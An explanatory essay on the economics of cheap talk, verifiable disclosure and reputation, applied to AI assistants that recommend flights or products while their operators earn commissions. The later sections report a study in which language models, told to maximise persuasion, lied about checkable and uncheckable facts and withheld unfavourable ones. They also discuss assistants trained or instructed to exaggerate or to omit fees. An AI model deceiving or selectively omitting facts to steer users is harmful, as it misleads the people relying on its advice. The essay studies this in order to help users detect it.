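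Blume and colleagues report similar credulity in an experiment by Robert Forsythe, Russell Lundholm and Thomas Rietz. Sellers knew whether an asset's quality was low, medium or high, and could claim whatever they liked. The theory predicted that buyers would be too sceptical for any trade to take place. Allowing sellers to talk increased sales, but mainly because buyers believed exaggerated claims and often bid more than the asset was worth.

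Practice made little difference in Cai and Wang's game. In a session of 31 rounds with a bias of 4, speakers averaged 40 points in the first five rounds and 42 in the last six, compared with 29 in equilibrium. Deference to experts doesn't seem to explain the results either, since over-communication persisted when the speaker's own information was sometimes wrong. But Minozzi and Woon (2016) found in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* that exaggeration increased over time in a game with two competing speakers.

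### Conscience or limited reasoning?

One explanation is that people dislike lying. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) reviews the evidence. Uri Gneezy found in 2005 that speakers considered how much a lie would hurt the listener. They were also less willing to take a selfish option if it required a lie, even when the money was split the same way. In 2019 Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined new experiments with a review of earlier ones, in which people privately observed something such as a die roll and could misreport it for money. They concluded that people dislike both lying and looking like liars. Santiago Sánchez-Pagés and Marc Vorsatz also attributed over-communication to such preferences after a 2007 experiment with speakers and listeners. In a later experiment, they found that speakers stayed silent to avoid lying outright.

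Bigger lies may feel worse, which could explain why people exaggerate only so far. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani in which the penalty for a lie grows with its size. Every speaker in the model overstates the truth, but a listener who understands this can work out the true number, as long as there is no upper limit on what a speaker can claim.

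People may start from the literal truth and reason only a few steps from there, as in Franke's model of iterated best response. This rival explanation doesn't assume that people feel bad about lying. Suppose the true number is between 1 and 5 and the bias is 2. The table shows what speakers say if they stop after different numbers of steps.

| Speaker's reasoning | Sees 1 | Sees 2 | Sees 3 | Sees 4 | Sees 5 |
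|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Expects the listener to believe any message | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expects the listener to correct for that exaggeration | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reasons one step further | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Only speakers in the last row reveal nothing. If some speakers stop at an earlier row, messages will be informative on average, even though most speakers would lie whenever they thought lying would benefit them.

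In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009) had students play this game with biases of 0, 1 and 2, and tracked some speakers' eyes with a camera. Listeners earned 110 points for an exact match, 90 for missing by one and 57 for missing by two. Speakers earned more the closer the listener's guess was to the true number plus the bias. With no bias, speakers almost always told the truth and listeners believed them. With a bias of 2, the correlations were still around 0.3, although theory predicts zero. The paper classified 18 per cent of speakers as truth-tellers, 25 per cent as taking one step of reasoning, 25 per cent as taking two, 18 per cent as following the equilibrium, and 14 per cent as responding about as well as possible to how listeners actually behaved.

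Speakers said "1" in only 8 per cent of the rounds in which they had a reason to exaggerate. Wang and colleagues compare them to Henry Blodget, an analyst at Merrill Lynch during the technology bubble. The bank rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), and according to US regulators, Blodget gave no internet stock a 4 or a 5 from 1999 to 2001.

The eye-tracking suggests that speakers had trouble seeing the game from the listener's side. They looked about five times as long at the payoffs for the true number as at those for any other number, though the listener didn't know which number was true. With a bias of 2, speakers who paid more attention to the listener's payoffs told bigger lies, which is not what we would expect if concern for the listener restrained them. But the main experiment had usable eye-tracking data from only ten speakers. The speakers' pupils also widened more when they told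 bigger lies, which could be a sign of guilt or mental effort.

### An attempt to separate the two

Counting true messages can't show whether people lie as much as the theory predicts, because a speaker may tell the truth for selfish reasons. Lafky and colleagues cite an experiment by Matthias Sutter in which many speakers told the truth because they expected the listener not to believe it. In their own study, 240 students in Hong Kong played games with each other and reported dice rolls. In the main game, the speaker saw a colour and could say "blue", "green" or "either".

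| Listener's choice | If the colour is blue | If the colour is green |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80, 80 | 30, 10 |
| Y | 10, 10 | 10, 80 |
| Z | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

In equilibrium, the listener learns nothing and chooses the safe option, Z, which gives the speaker and listener 50 each. In practice, listeners averaged about 58. Speakers who saw blue said so 93 per cent of the time. Of those who saw green, 43 per cent said "blue", 4 per cent said "green" and 53 per cent said "either", which is true but vague. A selfish speaker could have reason to say "either", because a listener who took it literally would choose Z, the speaker's best outcome when the colour is green.

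To find out why speakers chose their messages, Lafky and colleagues put 160 of the students into two-person teams. Before each decision, teammates wrote to each other about what they expected the other side to do and what they recommended. Each then chose a message, and the computer sent one of the two at random, so both had a reason to explain themselves clearly. 85 per cent of messages were the most profitable available, given what the speakers said they expected. Payoffs came up in 95 per cent of the written explanations, and a wish to be honest in only 6 per cent. Speakers were no more truthful in rounds they knew would determine the listener's pay.

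If people are averse to lying, they should sometimes tell the truth even when they expect a lie to earn them more money. When the colour was green, only 6 per cent of messages were truths that the speaker expected to earn less than a lie, while 24 per cent were lies that the speaker expected to earn less than the truth. In a second game, where speakers announced which of two moves they were about to make, unprofitable truths were more common than unprofitable lies, at 34 per cent against 10 per cent.

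In the dice task, which involved no listener to outwit, students rolled two dice on a computer and earned more for reporting a higher number, whatever they had rolled. When asked for the lower of the two, 28 per cent told the truth, 58 per cent falsely claimed a six and 14 per cent told a smaller lie. So some people give up money to be honest, or at least to lie less. But honesty about the dice was a poor guide to honesty in the other games. Speakers who were truthful about the dice were somewhat more truthful about the colours. The difference was significant when Lafky and colleagues compared group averages, but not in their main analysis of individuals, which covered only 78 speakers and could easily have missed a moderate link.

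Lafky and colleagues conclude that limited reasoning is the main cause of over-communication. Their team design may favour that conclusion slightly, because discussing tactics could make people more calculating. Among the 80 students who played alone, 17 per cent of messages were "green", compared with 4 per cent in the teams.

### A simpler game

If people reveal too much because they stop reasoning too early, they should come closer to equilibrium when reaching it takes fewer steps. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, had 118 students in Taiwan play 20 rounds of the game from *Pinocchio's Pupil* and then up to 40 rounds of a version with only the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Babbling is the only equilibrium in the first game when the bias is 2, and in the second when it is 1.

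| Game | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five numbers, bias 2 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Three numbers, bias 1 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

The first row closely resembles Cai and Wang's results in Los Angeles. In the simpler game, people came closer to babbling, though they still revealed some information. Of the 59 speakers, 20 sent more sophisticated messages than before and only 6 sent less sophisticated ones.

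Limited reasoning explains this well. In the three-number game, a speaker needs two steps of reasoning beyond telling the truth to reach "always say 3". In the five-number game, it takes three steps to reach "always say 5". Hsieh and Wang add that speakers may expect less of their listeners in a more complicated game. But a dislike of big lies would have a similar effect, since a speaker who sees 1 has to overstate it by four to say 5 but by only two to say 3. Experience could also have contributed, because everyone played the three-number game second, although behaviour changed little within either game.

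### What carries over to an AI speaker

The effect of bias should carry over to AI, because it depends on the payoffs rather than on who is talking. If an assistant's training or instructions reward it for making sales, a user should expect to learn less from its recommendations when that reward conflicts more with her interests.

The listeners' credulity should carry over to AI assistants, since the users are still people. Cai and Wang's participants knew the speaker's exact bias and could look up the speaker's payoffs, but they still believed too much of what they were told. A traveller who has never heard of the operator's commission has even less reason to be sceptical.

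Human speakers may be more honest than the theory predicts because they dislike lying, because working out a good lie takes effort, or because they start with the truth and reason only a step or two from there. A language model doesn't acquire any of these traits just by learning to write fluently. It may pick up some of them from the human writing it learns from, and its developer can train it to be more honest than most people. But a developer could also train it to increase sales. If exaggerated recommendations sold more, this training would make them more common, even if the model never reasoned about what the user expects. The training could also draw on millions of conversations, whereas Cai and Wang's students had at most 31 rounds.

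Cai and Wang's figures suggest how many points a listener could lose this way. Suppose she chooses 7 whenever she hears "9". With their human speakers and a bias of 4, she would average about 75 points after that message, because people who said "9" had tended to see a fairly high number. If every speaker said "9" regardless of the truth, choosing 7 would earn her only about 61 points, while ignoring the message would earn her 72.

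## What can be learned from a speaker who leaves things out but does not lie?

The speakers in Cai and Wang's game could name any number they liked, because listeners had no way to check it. An assistant that quotes a fare has less freedom, since the traveller will see the real price before she pays. But it can still leave the fare out. Economists call this situation a disclosure game, in which the speaker can show evidence or withhold it, but can't forge it. Sobel points out that the doctor with the framed degree doesn't have to display all of her diplomas.

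The classic sources for the theory are Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) and Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more a customer buys. He can report each piece, conceal it, or describe it vaguely, but he can't misreport it, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or because the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom found that the salesman will reveal everything if reporting costs nothing and the customer can tell when he is holding something back.

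The seller's interests conflict with the customer's as sharply as Sally's did with Rayco's when she wanted the demanding job regardless of her ability. Even so, Milgrom's customer learns all there is to know, while Rayco learned nothing from Sally.

### How silence unravels

Suppose a laboratory rates products from 1 to 5, with each rating equally likely. A seller knows his product's rating and can either show the customer the laboratory's certificate or say nothing. He wants her to think as highly of the product as possible.

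If no seller showed a certificate, the buyer would expect the average rating, which is 3, so a seller with a 5 would gain by showing his. Once all the sellers with a 5 do so, the buyer knows that any silent seller has a 4 or less, and she lowers her estimate for silent sellers to 2.5. That makes silence less attractive to sellers with a 4, and the same reasoning continues down the scale.

| Ratings of the silent sellers | Customer's estimate after silence | Best-rated silent seller would gain by disclosing? |
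|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | Yes (5 instead of 3) |
| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | Yes (4 instead of 2.5) |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | Yes (3 instead of 2) |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Yes (2 instead of 1.5) |
| 1 only | 1 | No |

Economists call this process unravelling. By the end, only sellers with a 1 have no reason to speak, and the customer assumes the worst of anyone who stays silent. She treats vagueness the same way. If a seller says "at least 3", she takes it to mean exactly 3, because a seller with a 4 or a 5 would have said so. Milgrom calls her strategy "extreme skepticism".

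Sellers as a group gain nothing from disclosure, since the customer's estimates average 3 whether every seller discloses or none does. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 would prefer that everyone kept quiet, but they can't stop the others from showing their certificates.

### What the argument needs

A customer can reliably infer a bad rating from silence only if they know that the seller has a rating to show. Suppose that the laboratory has never tested half of all products, and that these are as good on average as the rest. A seller with a 1 or a 2 can then keep quiet and pass their product off as untested. Out of 100 products, the silent ones are the 50 without a rating, 10 with a 1 and 10 with a 2, so the customer's estimate after silence is about 2.6. Sellers with a 3 or more still show their certificates.

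Disclosure also has to be free or nearly free. If showing the certificate costs a seller the equivalent of 1.2 rating points, the unravelling stops partway. Sellers with a 5 or a 4 still disclose, but a seller with a 3 would net only 1.8 by disclosing, compared with 2 by staying silent along with the 1s and 2s. The silent sellers then include some with mediocre products as well as those with bad ones.

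If anyone could print a certificate, every seller would show a 5 and the customer would ignore the certificates, so without verification the game is cheap talk again.

Finally, Milgrom's result depends on the customer being suspicious enough to work out why a seller might have said nothing. If she assumes that a product with no certificate is average, sellers with a 1 or a 2 will stay silent, and she will overrate their products every time. The seller doesn't have to be honest beyond not forging certificates.

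### Does an assistant's product comparison meet these conditions?

A traveller who asks a booking site's assistant to compare two flights can check the fares, departure times and baggage charges, but she can't verify the assistant's opinions and usually can't find out whether the operator earns a commission.

An assistant can disclose a fact with almost no effort, since adding a line to its answer takes a fraction of a second. But readers have limited patience, and under Grice's maxim of quantity, a helpful speaker leaves out what the listener doesn't need. A flight has dozens of features, and a good summary covers only a few. So an assistant may have an innocent reason for an omission, which the seller with the certificate doesn't have.

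The traveller also doesn't know what the assistant knows. If it doesn't mention a cheaper flight, the operator may have told it not to, or its search may not have returned one. Its answer would look the same to her in both cases, so she is like the customer who can't tell a bad product from an untested one.

The user probably isn't suspicious when an assistant leaves something out. To infer anything from a missing fact, she has to notice that it is missing and have some idea of what the assistant's incentives favor.

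An assistant's comparison usually meets the verifiability condition only partly and the free disclosure condition almost fully, so a user shouldn't expect unravelling to happen by itself.

### Do people treat silence as bad news?

Even in a laboratory that meets the other conditions, listeners may not be suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), speakers chose whether to disclose private information to a listener, and both sides were asked what they believed. Speakers disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected listeners to respond, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many listeners weren't sceptical enough about what had been withheld, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses.

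The speakers' accuracy suggests that they had good reason to stay silent. In the laboratory example, a seller with a 2 should disclose if customers take silence to mean 1.5. If customers take it to mean 2.3, he should keep quiet, and their belief stops the unravelling.

Unravelling has also failed outside the laboratory. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) cites studies of food nutrition labels (Mathios, 2000) and restaurant hygiene grade cards (Jin and Leslie, 2003).

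### What changes when speakers can't lie

Fréchette and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which shows how much difference verifiability makes when everything else stays the same. In it, 384 New York University students played 25 rounds in fixed roles, with a new partner each round. In every round, the computer drew a ball from an urn containing one red ball and two blue ones. The listener earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly. The speaker earned $2 whenever the listener guessed red, whatever the ball's actual colour.

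The speaker could say "red", say "blue" or send no message. In half of the sessions, speakers could do any of these whichever ball they had. In the other half, messages were verifiable, so a speaker with a blue ball could say "blue" or nothing, but not "red".

The experiment also varied how firmly speakers were committed to a plan. Before seeing the ball, the speaker chose a plan for what to say about each colour, and the listener saw this plan. The speaker then saw the ball and could secretly change the message. The computer followed the original plan with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 per cent, depending on the session, and otherwise sent the revised message. When the probability was 100 per cent and messages were unverifiable, the game was Bayesian persuasion, with the speaker in the position of the prosecutor who designs an investigation.

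Fréchette and colleagues measured how much information speakers sent by calculating how well an ideally rational listener could have guessed the ball's colour from their messages. The measure is the correlation between the colour and that listener's guess, so 1 means perfect guesses and 0 means the messages never helped. Each cell gives the prediction, followed by the result from the last ten rounds.

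| Messages | Plan binds 20% of the time | Plan binds 80% of the time | Plan always binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | 1.00, 0.90 | 0.57, 0.85 | 0.50, 0.77 |
| Unverifiable | 0, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.32 | 0.50, 0.34 |

The left-hand column comes closest to an ordinary conversation, in which the speaker knows the facts and decides what to say. Speakers who couldn't lie revealed nearly everything, while those who could lie revealed nothing that would have changed a rational listener's guess. (Their messages did contain a little information. A rational listener would have put the chance of red at 41 per cent on average when the ball was red and at 30 per cent when it was blue, but neither figure is high enough to make "red" the better guess.)

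The contrast is sharper in the revised messages in the middle column because speakers chose them after seeing the ball. These messages alone would have scored 0.99 when they were verifiable and 0.02 when they weren't, even though the speakers had the same financial reason to mislead under both rules.

Real listeners learned less from the messages than an ideal listener would have, but they still did much better when the messages were verifiable. In the sessions where the plan was always binding, the correlation between the ball and the listeners' actual guesses was 0.68 with verifiable messages and 0.22 with unverifiable ones.

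### When silence becomes normal

The right-hand column contains a warning about speakers who set their policy in advance. Theory predicts that a speaker who can't lie will reveal less when his plan is binding. His best plan is never to say "red", even though he wins when the listener guesses red. In 30 typical rounds, 10 balls are red and 20 are blue. He stays silent about all the red balls and half of the blue ones, and says "blue" about the rest. Because he is silent about red balls too, the listener can't take silence as a sign of blue. Red and blue are equally likely when she hears nothing, so she loses nothing by guessing red. The speaker then wins 20 of the 30 rounds, compared with 10 if he always revealed the colour.

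Most speakers in the experiment did not exploit this fully, which is why the result was 0.77 instead of 0.50. Fréchette and colleagues suggest that some of them were "commitment blind", choosing their plans as if they couldn't bind themselves. When messages are verifiable, such a speaker says "red" whenever he can, which reveals everything. When messages are unverifiable, he says "red" every time and conveys nothing. The same mistake makes speakers too informative with verifiable messages and not informative enough with unverifiable ones, which accounts for much of the gap between 0.77 and 0.34.

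A company that writes instructions for an assistant may be less likely to make this mistake than a student using an on-screen slider. Suppose an operator tells its assistant never to bring up baggage charges, even for flights on which bags are free. The assistant could follow this instruction without saying anything false, but users would get used to answers that don't mention bags, and they could no longer infer anything about a particular flight from the omission.

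### When only some claims can be checked

Most advice mixes claims the listener could check, by spending time or money, with claims she couldn't. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) built a game called MixTalk around this mix and had language models play both sides. The speaker might be applying for a job, making a health insurance claim or selling a used car. The speaker had 12 facts about the applicant, claim or car in the smaller version of the game and 24 in the larger one, each scored from 0 to 4. The listener could check half of these facts. With a used car, she could check the service record and whether anyone else had a legal claim on the car, but not how comfortable it was to ride in.

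A round went as follows:

1. The speaker chose which scores to state and what numbers to give, paying a small cost for each. It also wrote a short persuasive note.
2. The listener could pay to check a few of the scores, between two and four in the smaller version and between three and eight in the larger one. Some checks were unreliable.
3. The listener estimated all the scores, including those that the speaker had left out. It earned more for accuracy and less for every check.
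4. The speaker earned more if the listener's estimates were accurate for some scores and high for others. If a fully reliable check had contradicted any of its claims, it lost this whole reward.

Both sides knew these rules. Each of five models played each role against all five, for 90 rounds per pairing in each version of the game. The table shows how they behaved as speakers in the smaller version. The first column gives the share of the facts that a speaker left out, and the other two show how far its claims departed from the truth. All three are weighted by importance.

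| Speaker | Left out | False claims that could be checked | False claims that couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-4.1-mini left out about half of the facts that mattered but told no lies. The three models that stated the most facts lied more about facts the listener couldn't check. Most of them also lied about facts the listener could check, even though a single exposed lie could lose them the round's reward. Kimi-K2-Thinking did well with this approach in the smaller version and less well in the larger one, where listeners caught it more often.

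These figures measure how well models play the game when told to win it, not how honest they would be with a real customer. Speakers had instructions to maximise their payoff through persuasion and to give plausible reasons, such as privacy, for anything they left out.

Across both versions, the models earned similar amounts as speakers, averaging from 0.45 to 0.52, but as listeners they ranged from −0.09 to 0.56. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the better a model is in one role, the worse it tends to be in the other, but five models is a small sample for such a claim, and GPT-4.1-mini did poorly in both. Its estimates as a listener were almost as accurate as the best model's, but it came last because it spent at least twice as much on checks as any other model without learning more from them.

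Choosing carefully which claims to check can therefore matter as much as being willing to check them. Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning a spending limit and a summary of which claims the most successful listeners had checked. In the larger version, it then spent 19 per cent less on checks and earned 6 per cent more, and its estimates were no less accurate.

The models were not very suspicious of omissions. In the larger version, speakers left out at least half of what mattered, yet three of the listeners (Kimi-K2-Thinking, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and GPT-4.1-mini) gave the missing facts almost exactly the scores they would have expected without any message. This resembles the customer who assumes that a product with no certificate is average. It may be less of a mistake here, because speakers had to give something up to state a fact and could have left facts out to avoid that.

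Mahmud and colleagues also replayed the game between one speaker, Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning, and one listener, GPT-5-mini, under two other sets of rules. When the listener could check nothing and the speaker could make claims without penalty, the speaker lied much more. When the listener automatically saw the true value of everything the speaker mentioned, the speaker largely stopped lying about checkable facts and left out unfavourable facts instead. The listener's estimates were most accurate under this last rule and least accurate when it could check nothing. Theory predicts this order, and Fréchette and colleagues found the same order with students, but the result here comes from a single pair of models.

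### Ask for the fact that could be checked

A user can't make an assistant disclose everything, but asking about a particular fact brings it closer to Milgrom's conditions. If she asks what each flight costs in total with one checked bag, she can check the answer against the airline's own page, whereas she can't check an opinion about which flight is better value. If the assistant still leaves out the fact she asked for, she can no longer assume it was only being brief.

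A listener can learn little from silence when the speaker often leaves out good news as well as bad. As an invented example, suppose half of all flights charge for a checked bag. An assistant that favours some airlines never volunteers a charge, and it mentions free bags on only one in five of the flights that offer them. A traveller who doesn't ask hears nothing about bags on 90 flights out of 100, and 50 of those 90 charge. Silence should therefore raise her estimate of the chance of a charge only from 50 to about 56 per cent.

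Now suppose she asks whether the fare includes a bag. The assistant says yes for 45 of the 50 flights where it does, and lacks the information for the other five. For the 50 flights that charge, it changes the subject, because she could easily expose a false "yes". She therefore gets no answer for 55 flights, 50 of which charge for bags. When she gets no answer, the chance that the flight charges rises from 50 to 91 per cent.

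The method is weaker when the assistant often lacks the information. If it lacked the information for half of all flights, a missing answer would mean a charge only 67 per cent of the time. "I don't have that information" is cheap talk, because she can't see what the assistant has access to. She can partly get around this by asking the same question about both flights. An assistant that gives the baggage charge for one airline but not the other has shown that it can look up such charges, so a lack of information is a less plausible excuse. In any case, she knows from a missing answer which fact to look up herself.

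If the assistant answers a different question from the one the traveller asked, she should ask hers again. If Bronston had been asked a second time about his own accounts, he would have had to tell the truth, refuse to answer, or tell a lie that bank records could expose.

A user will usually learn more by asking about the price, the charges and the cheapest alternative than by asking about motives, because she can't check a "no" to a question such as "Does anyone pay you to recommend this?" An assistant that serves a sponsor may also answer the factual questions falsely, as several models in MixTalk did even when the listener could check the facts. But she can catch a false answer to these questions by checking it. If she can check only a few claims, the most useful ones to check are those that would change her decision.

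## Do penalties, reputation or a second speaker make a biased speaker more credible?

A listener who can't check a claim straight away often learns later whether it was true. A client eventually learns how her fund did, and a traveller finds out whether the flight was as convenient as the assistant said. A speaker who expects this may have reasons to be honest that the cheap-talk model leaves out, such as a penalty for lying or the loss of future business. The listener can also ask somebody else, or give more weight to what the speaker says in front of other people.

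### Penalties for lying

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty for lying to Crawford and Sobel's model of the adviser and his client. The penalty might come from an audit that sometimes catches false reports, the effort of falsifying records, or the adviser's own dislike of lying. If the right share is *t* and the adviser says *m*, the penalty is *k*(*m* − *t*)², so it grows with the size of the lie. If *k* is zero, lying carries no penalty, as in Crawford and Sobel's original model.

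Suppose his bias is 0.25, which is enough to make cheap talk worthless. Let *k* be 1, so that overstating the share by ten points is as bad for him as having her invest ten points more or less than he wants. Kartik's formulas then give these results.

| Right share | Adviser says | Client invests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
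| Anything above 0.66 | 1 | 0.83 |

Almost every claim in the table is false, yet the client can work out the truth from most of them. The adviser exaggerates because the client expects him to. If the right share were 0.20 and he said so, she would assume he was exaggerating and invest only 0.06. He therefore incurs penalties for lying even though most of his lies don't fool her.

The system breaks down near the top, where the adviser runs out of higher numbers to claim and so makes the same claim for different true values. Kartik proved that some of this pooling remains however heavy the penalty is. Even so, the client's expected squared error in this example is only about 0.003, compared with 0.083 if lying carries no penalty and 0.063 if she lets the adviser choose the amount himself.

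A weak penalty helps much less. In Kartik's model, the adviser's claims become worthless once his bias reaches *k* + 0.25, so a penalty of *k* = 0.05 raises the limit only from 0.25 to 0.30. The client also has to know how much the adviser exaggerates. If she took "0.40" literally, she would invest twice what she should. Cai and Wang's experiment suggests that many people would discount the figure too little.

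An adviser can also avoid a penalty for false statements by staying silent, but this gains him nothing if the client is as suspicious of silence as Milgrom's customer. If the client is that suspicious and the adviser's bias is large, the result in Kartik's model is nearly full disclosure when the penalty is very heavy and babbling when it is negligible.

### Who pays when an assistant misleads someone?

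In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of buying the ticket. This was wrong, as a page linked from the answer showed, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had denied liability for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

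The tribunal found Air Canada liable because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a company can be liable for a chatbot's false answer without proof that the company meant to deceive.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't need to prove intent to deceive. It considers the overall impression a company gives, so a company can break the rule without saying anything false. An answer like Bronston's, which wasn't perjury, could be deceptive if a company gave it to a customer. In 2023, FTC staff applied this thinking to AI, writing that people should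 know when an answer steers them towards a product because of a commercial relationship.

The company bears these penalties, not the model. Kartik's adviser considers what he would lose by lying, but a language model has no money to lose. A fine affects its answers only if someone responds by changing the model's training, its instructions or the checks on its output. The party that pays may also be unable to fix the problem. Moffatt's claim was against the operator, whereas only the developer could correct a fault in a model's training.

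Small claims may not be enough to stop a company from misleading its customers. Suppose the company earns $20 from each misleading recommendation, and one customer in 500 sues and wins $800. The penalty then averages $1.60 per recommendation. The FTC could penalize the company more heavily, but it usually can't fine a company for deception unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

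Moffatt could also point to a definite statement that contradicted a written policy. An opinion such as "this flight suits you better" is harder to disprove, so penalties add more credibility to factual claims about fares and refunds than to recommendations.

### Building a reputation and cashing in on it

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a listener who isn't sure whether a speaker is on her side. She has to judge him by his record, so he gains from giving accurate and useful information. But a speaker who isn't on her side can build the same record and later exploit it.

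An invented example shows why the timing depends on what is at stake. Of every 100 advisers, 60 always tell the truth and 40 are hostile and gain whatever their clients lose. A client asks her adviser two yes-or-no questions. A wrong decision costs her $1 on the first question and $10 on the second. After each decision, she learns whether he told the truth.

If a hostile adviser lies about the first question, he gains $1 but exposes himself. His client will then ignore his advice on the second question and guess, which is worth $5 to him on average, for a total of $6. If he tells the truth first and lies on the second question, he gets $10. All 100 advisers therefore answer the first question truthfully, and the client learns nothing about whether her adviser is honest. She still thinks it 60 per cent likely that he is, so she follows his advice on the second question, and 40 clients in 100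 lose $10.

If the $10 question came first, a hostile adviser would lie at once. Such an adviser has the most reason to be honest when little is at stake, so a good record on small questions is weak evidence about large ones. Starting small helps against an adviser who is too impatient to wait. It can also suit both sides for other reasons. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analysed a repeated game in which only the listener knows how far her interests conflict with the speaker's, and found that the stakes rise over time if the potential conflict is large.

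In this example, one lie exposes the adviser because honest advisers never make mistakes. Benabou and Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to speakers whose information is imperfect, such as financial gurus. Because honest speakers are then sometimes wrong too, an opportunist can mislead people repeatedly without their ever being sure of it. Suppose honest advisers are right eight times in ten and hostile ones six times in ten, and a client thinks the two kinds are equally common. One wrong answer lowers her estimate of the chance that her adviser is honest from 50 to 33 per cent, and a few right answers restore it.

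### Fear of seeming biased

Concern for reputation can also make an honest speaker lie. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) gives the example of a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. If she says so, the policymaker she advises will think she is more likely to be racist and take her less seriously in future. So she may recommend affirmative action anyway.

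The same thing can happen with flights. Suppose half of advisers are honest and recommend the better of two flights nine times in ten, while the other half always recommend the more expensive one. The two flights are equally likely to be the better one. A traveller who later learns which flight was better should revise her opinion of the adviser as follows.

| Adviser recommended | Flight that was better | Chance that the adviser is honest |
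|---|---|---|
| Cheaper flight | Either | 100% |
| More expensive flight | More expensive flight | 47% |
| More expensive flight | Cheaper flight | 9% |

Recommending the more expensive flight damages the adviser's reputation even when the advice is good, and recommending the cheaper one improves it even when the advice is bad. A damaged reputation makes him less convincing the next time the more expensive flight really is better. His recommendation will make the traveller 90 per cent confident in that flight if she is certain he is honest, but only 62 per cent confident if she thinks there is a 47 per cent chance that he is.

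If honest advisers recommend the cheaper flight just to protect their influence over later decisions, the traveller learns less from that advice. Biased advisers start recommending it too, because recommending the more expensive flight now makes them look even more biased. Morris proved that if the later decision matters enough to honest advisers, their current advice conveys no information.

Morris points out that reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps listeners identify them, and that these benefits may outweigh the harm. But users who praise an assistant whenever it recommends the cheapest option may be rewarding it for seeming unbiased, and could get worse advice as a result.

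### What an assistant's track record shows

A reputation is informative only if the current speaker earned it. Developers replace their models every few months, and an operator can rewrite an assistant's instructions overnight without changing its name. Last year's good advice is evidence about the company's habits, but not direct evidence about how a commission affects the new model's advice.

The record also contains little evidence, because users rarely check. Suppose an assistant recommends the worse flight for one booking in five, and a traveller investigates one booking in ten. On average, she will catch it once in every 50 bookings, or once in 25 years if she books two flights a year.

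Companies still have reputations to protect, and they have far more users than any human adviser has clients. A journalist who shows that an assistant favours a sponsor can cost its owner business across that whole user base. This threat deters bias most when the company expects to keep its users for a long time and when the favouritism is easy to demonstrate. A company that is short of money, or about to withdraw the product, has more reason to risk its reputation for immediate profit.

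A speaker also has more incentive to mislead on some questions than on others. *Cheap Talk Reputation and Coordination of Differentiated Experts*, which models customers who return to the same mechanics or doctors, finds that fully honest advice may not last if some services are much more profitable than others. An assistant might be reliable for years on questions that earn its owner nothing, but that record would be weak evidence about its advice on mortgages if its owner profits from them.

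### Playing two speakers off against each other

Suppose the client consults two fund advisers who both know the right share and both want her to invest 0.10 more than that. They give their figures at the same time, and she invests the lower one. If one adviser tells the truth, the other can't raise her investment by exaggerating, and he doesn't want to lower it, so he has no reason to lie. She can therefore learn the exact share, which neither adviser could credibly tell her alone.

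The trick fails if the advisers coordinate. If both add 0.10, she invests what they want, and neither has any reason to name a lower figure. The trick can also fail if they speak in turn, because the second adviser can agree with the first. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed that a decision maker who hears two experts in turn gains nothing from the more biased one if both lean the same way, but always benefits from consulting both if they lean in opposite directions.

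Two advisers who speak at the same time may disagree. Suppose one wants the client to invest 0.10 too much and the other 0.10 too little, and the first says "0.52" while the second says "0.50". The client needs a way to respond to such disagreement that gives neither adviser a reason to lie. According to Sobel, this is possible if the advisers' biases are small compared with the range of choices open to her, but the response may not be sensible.

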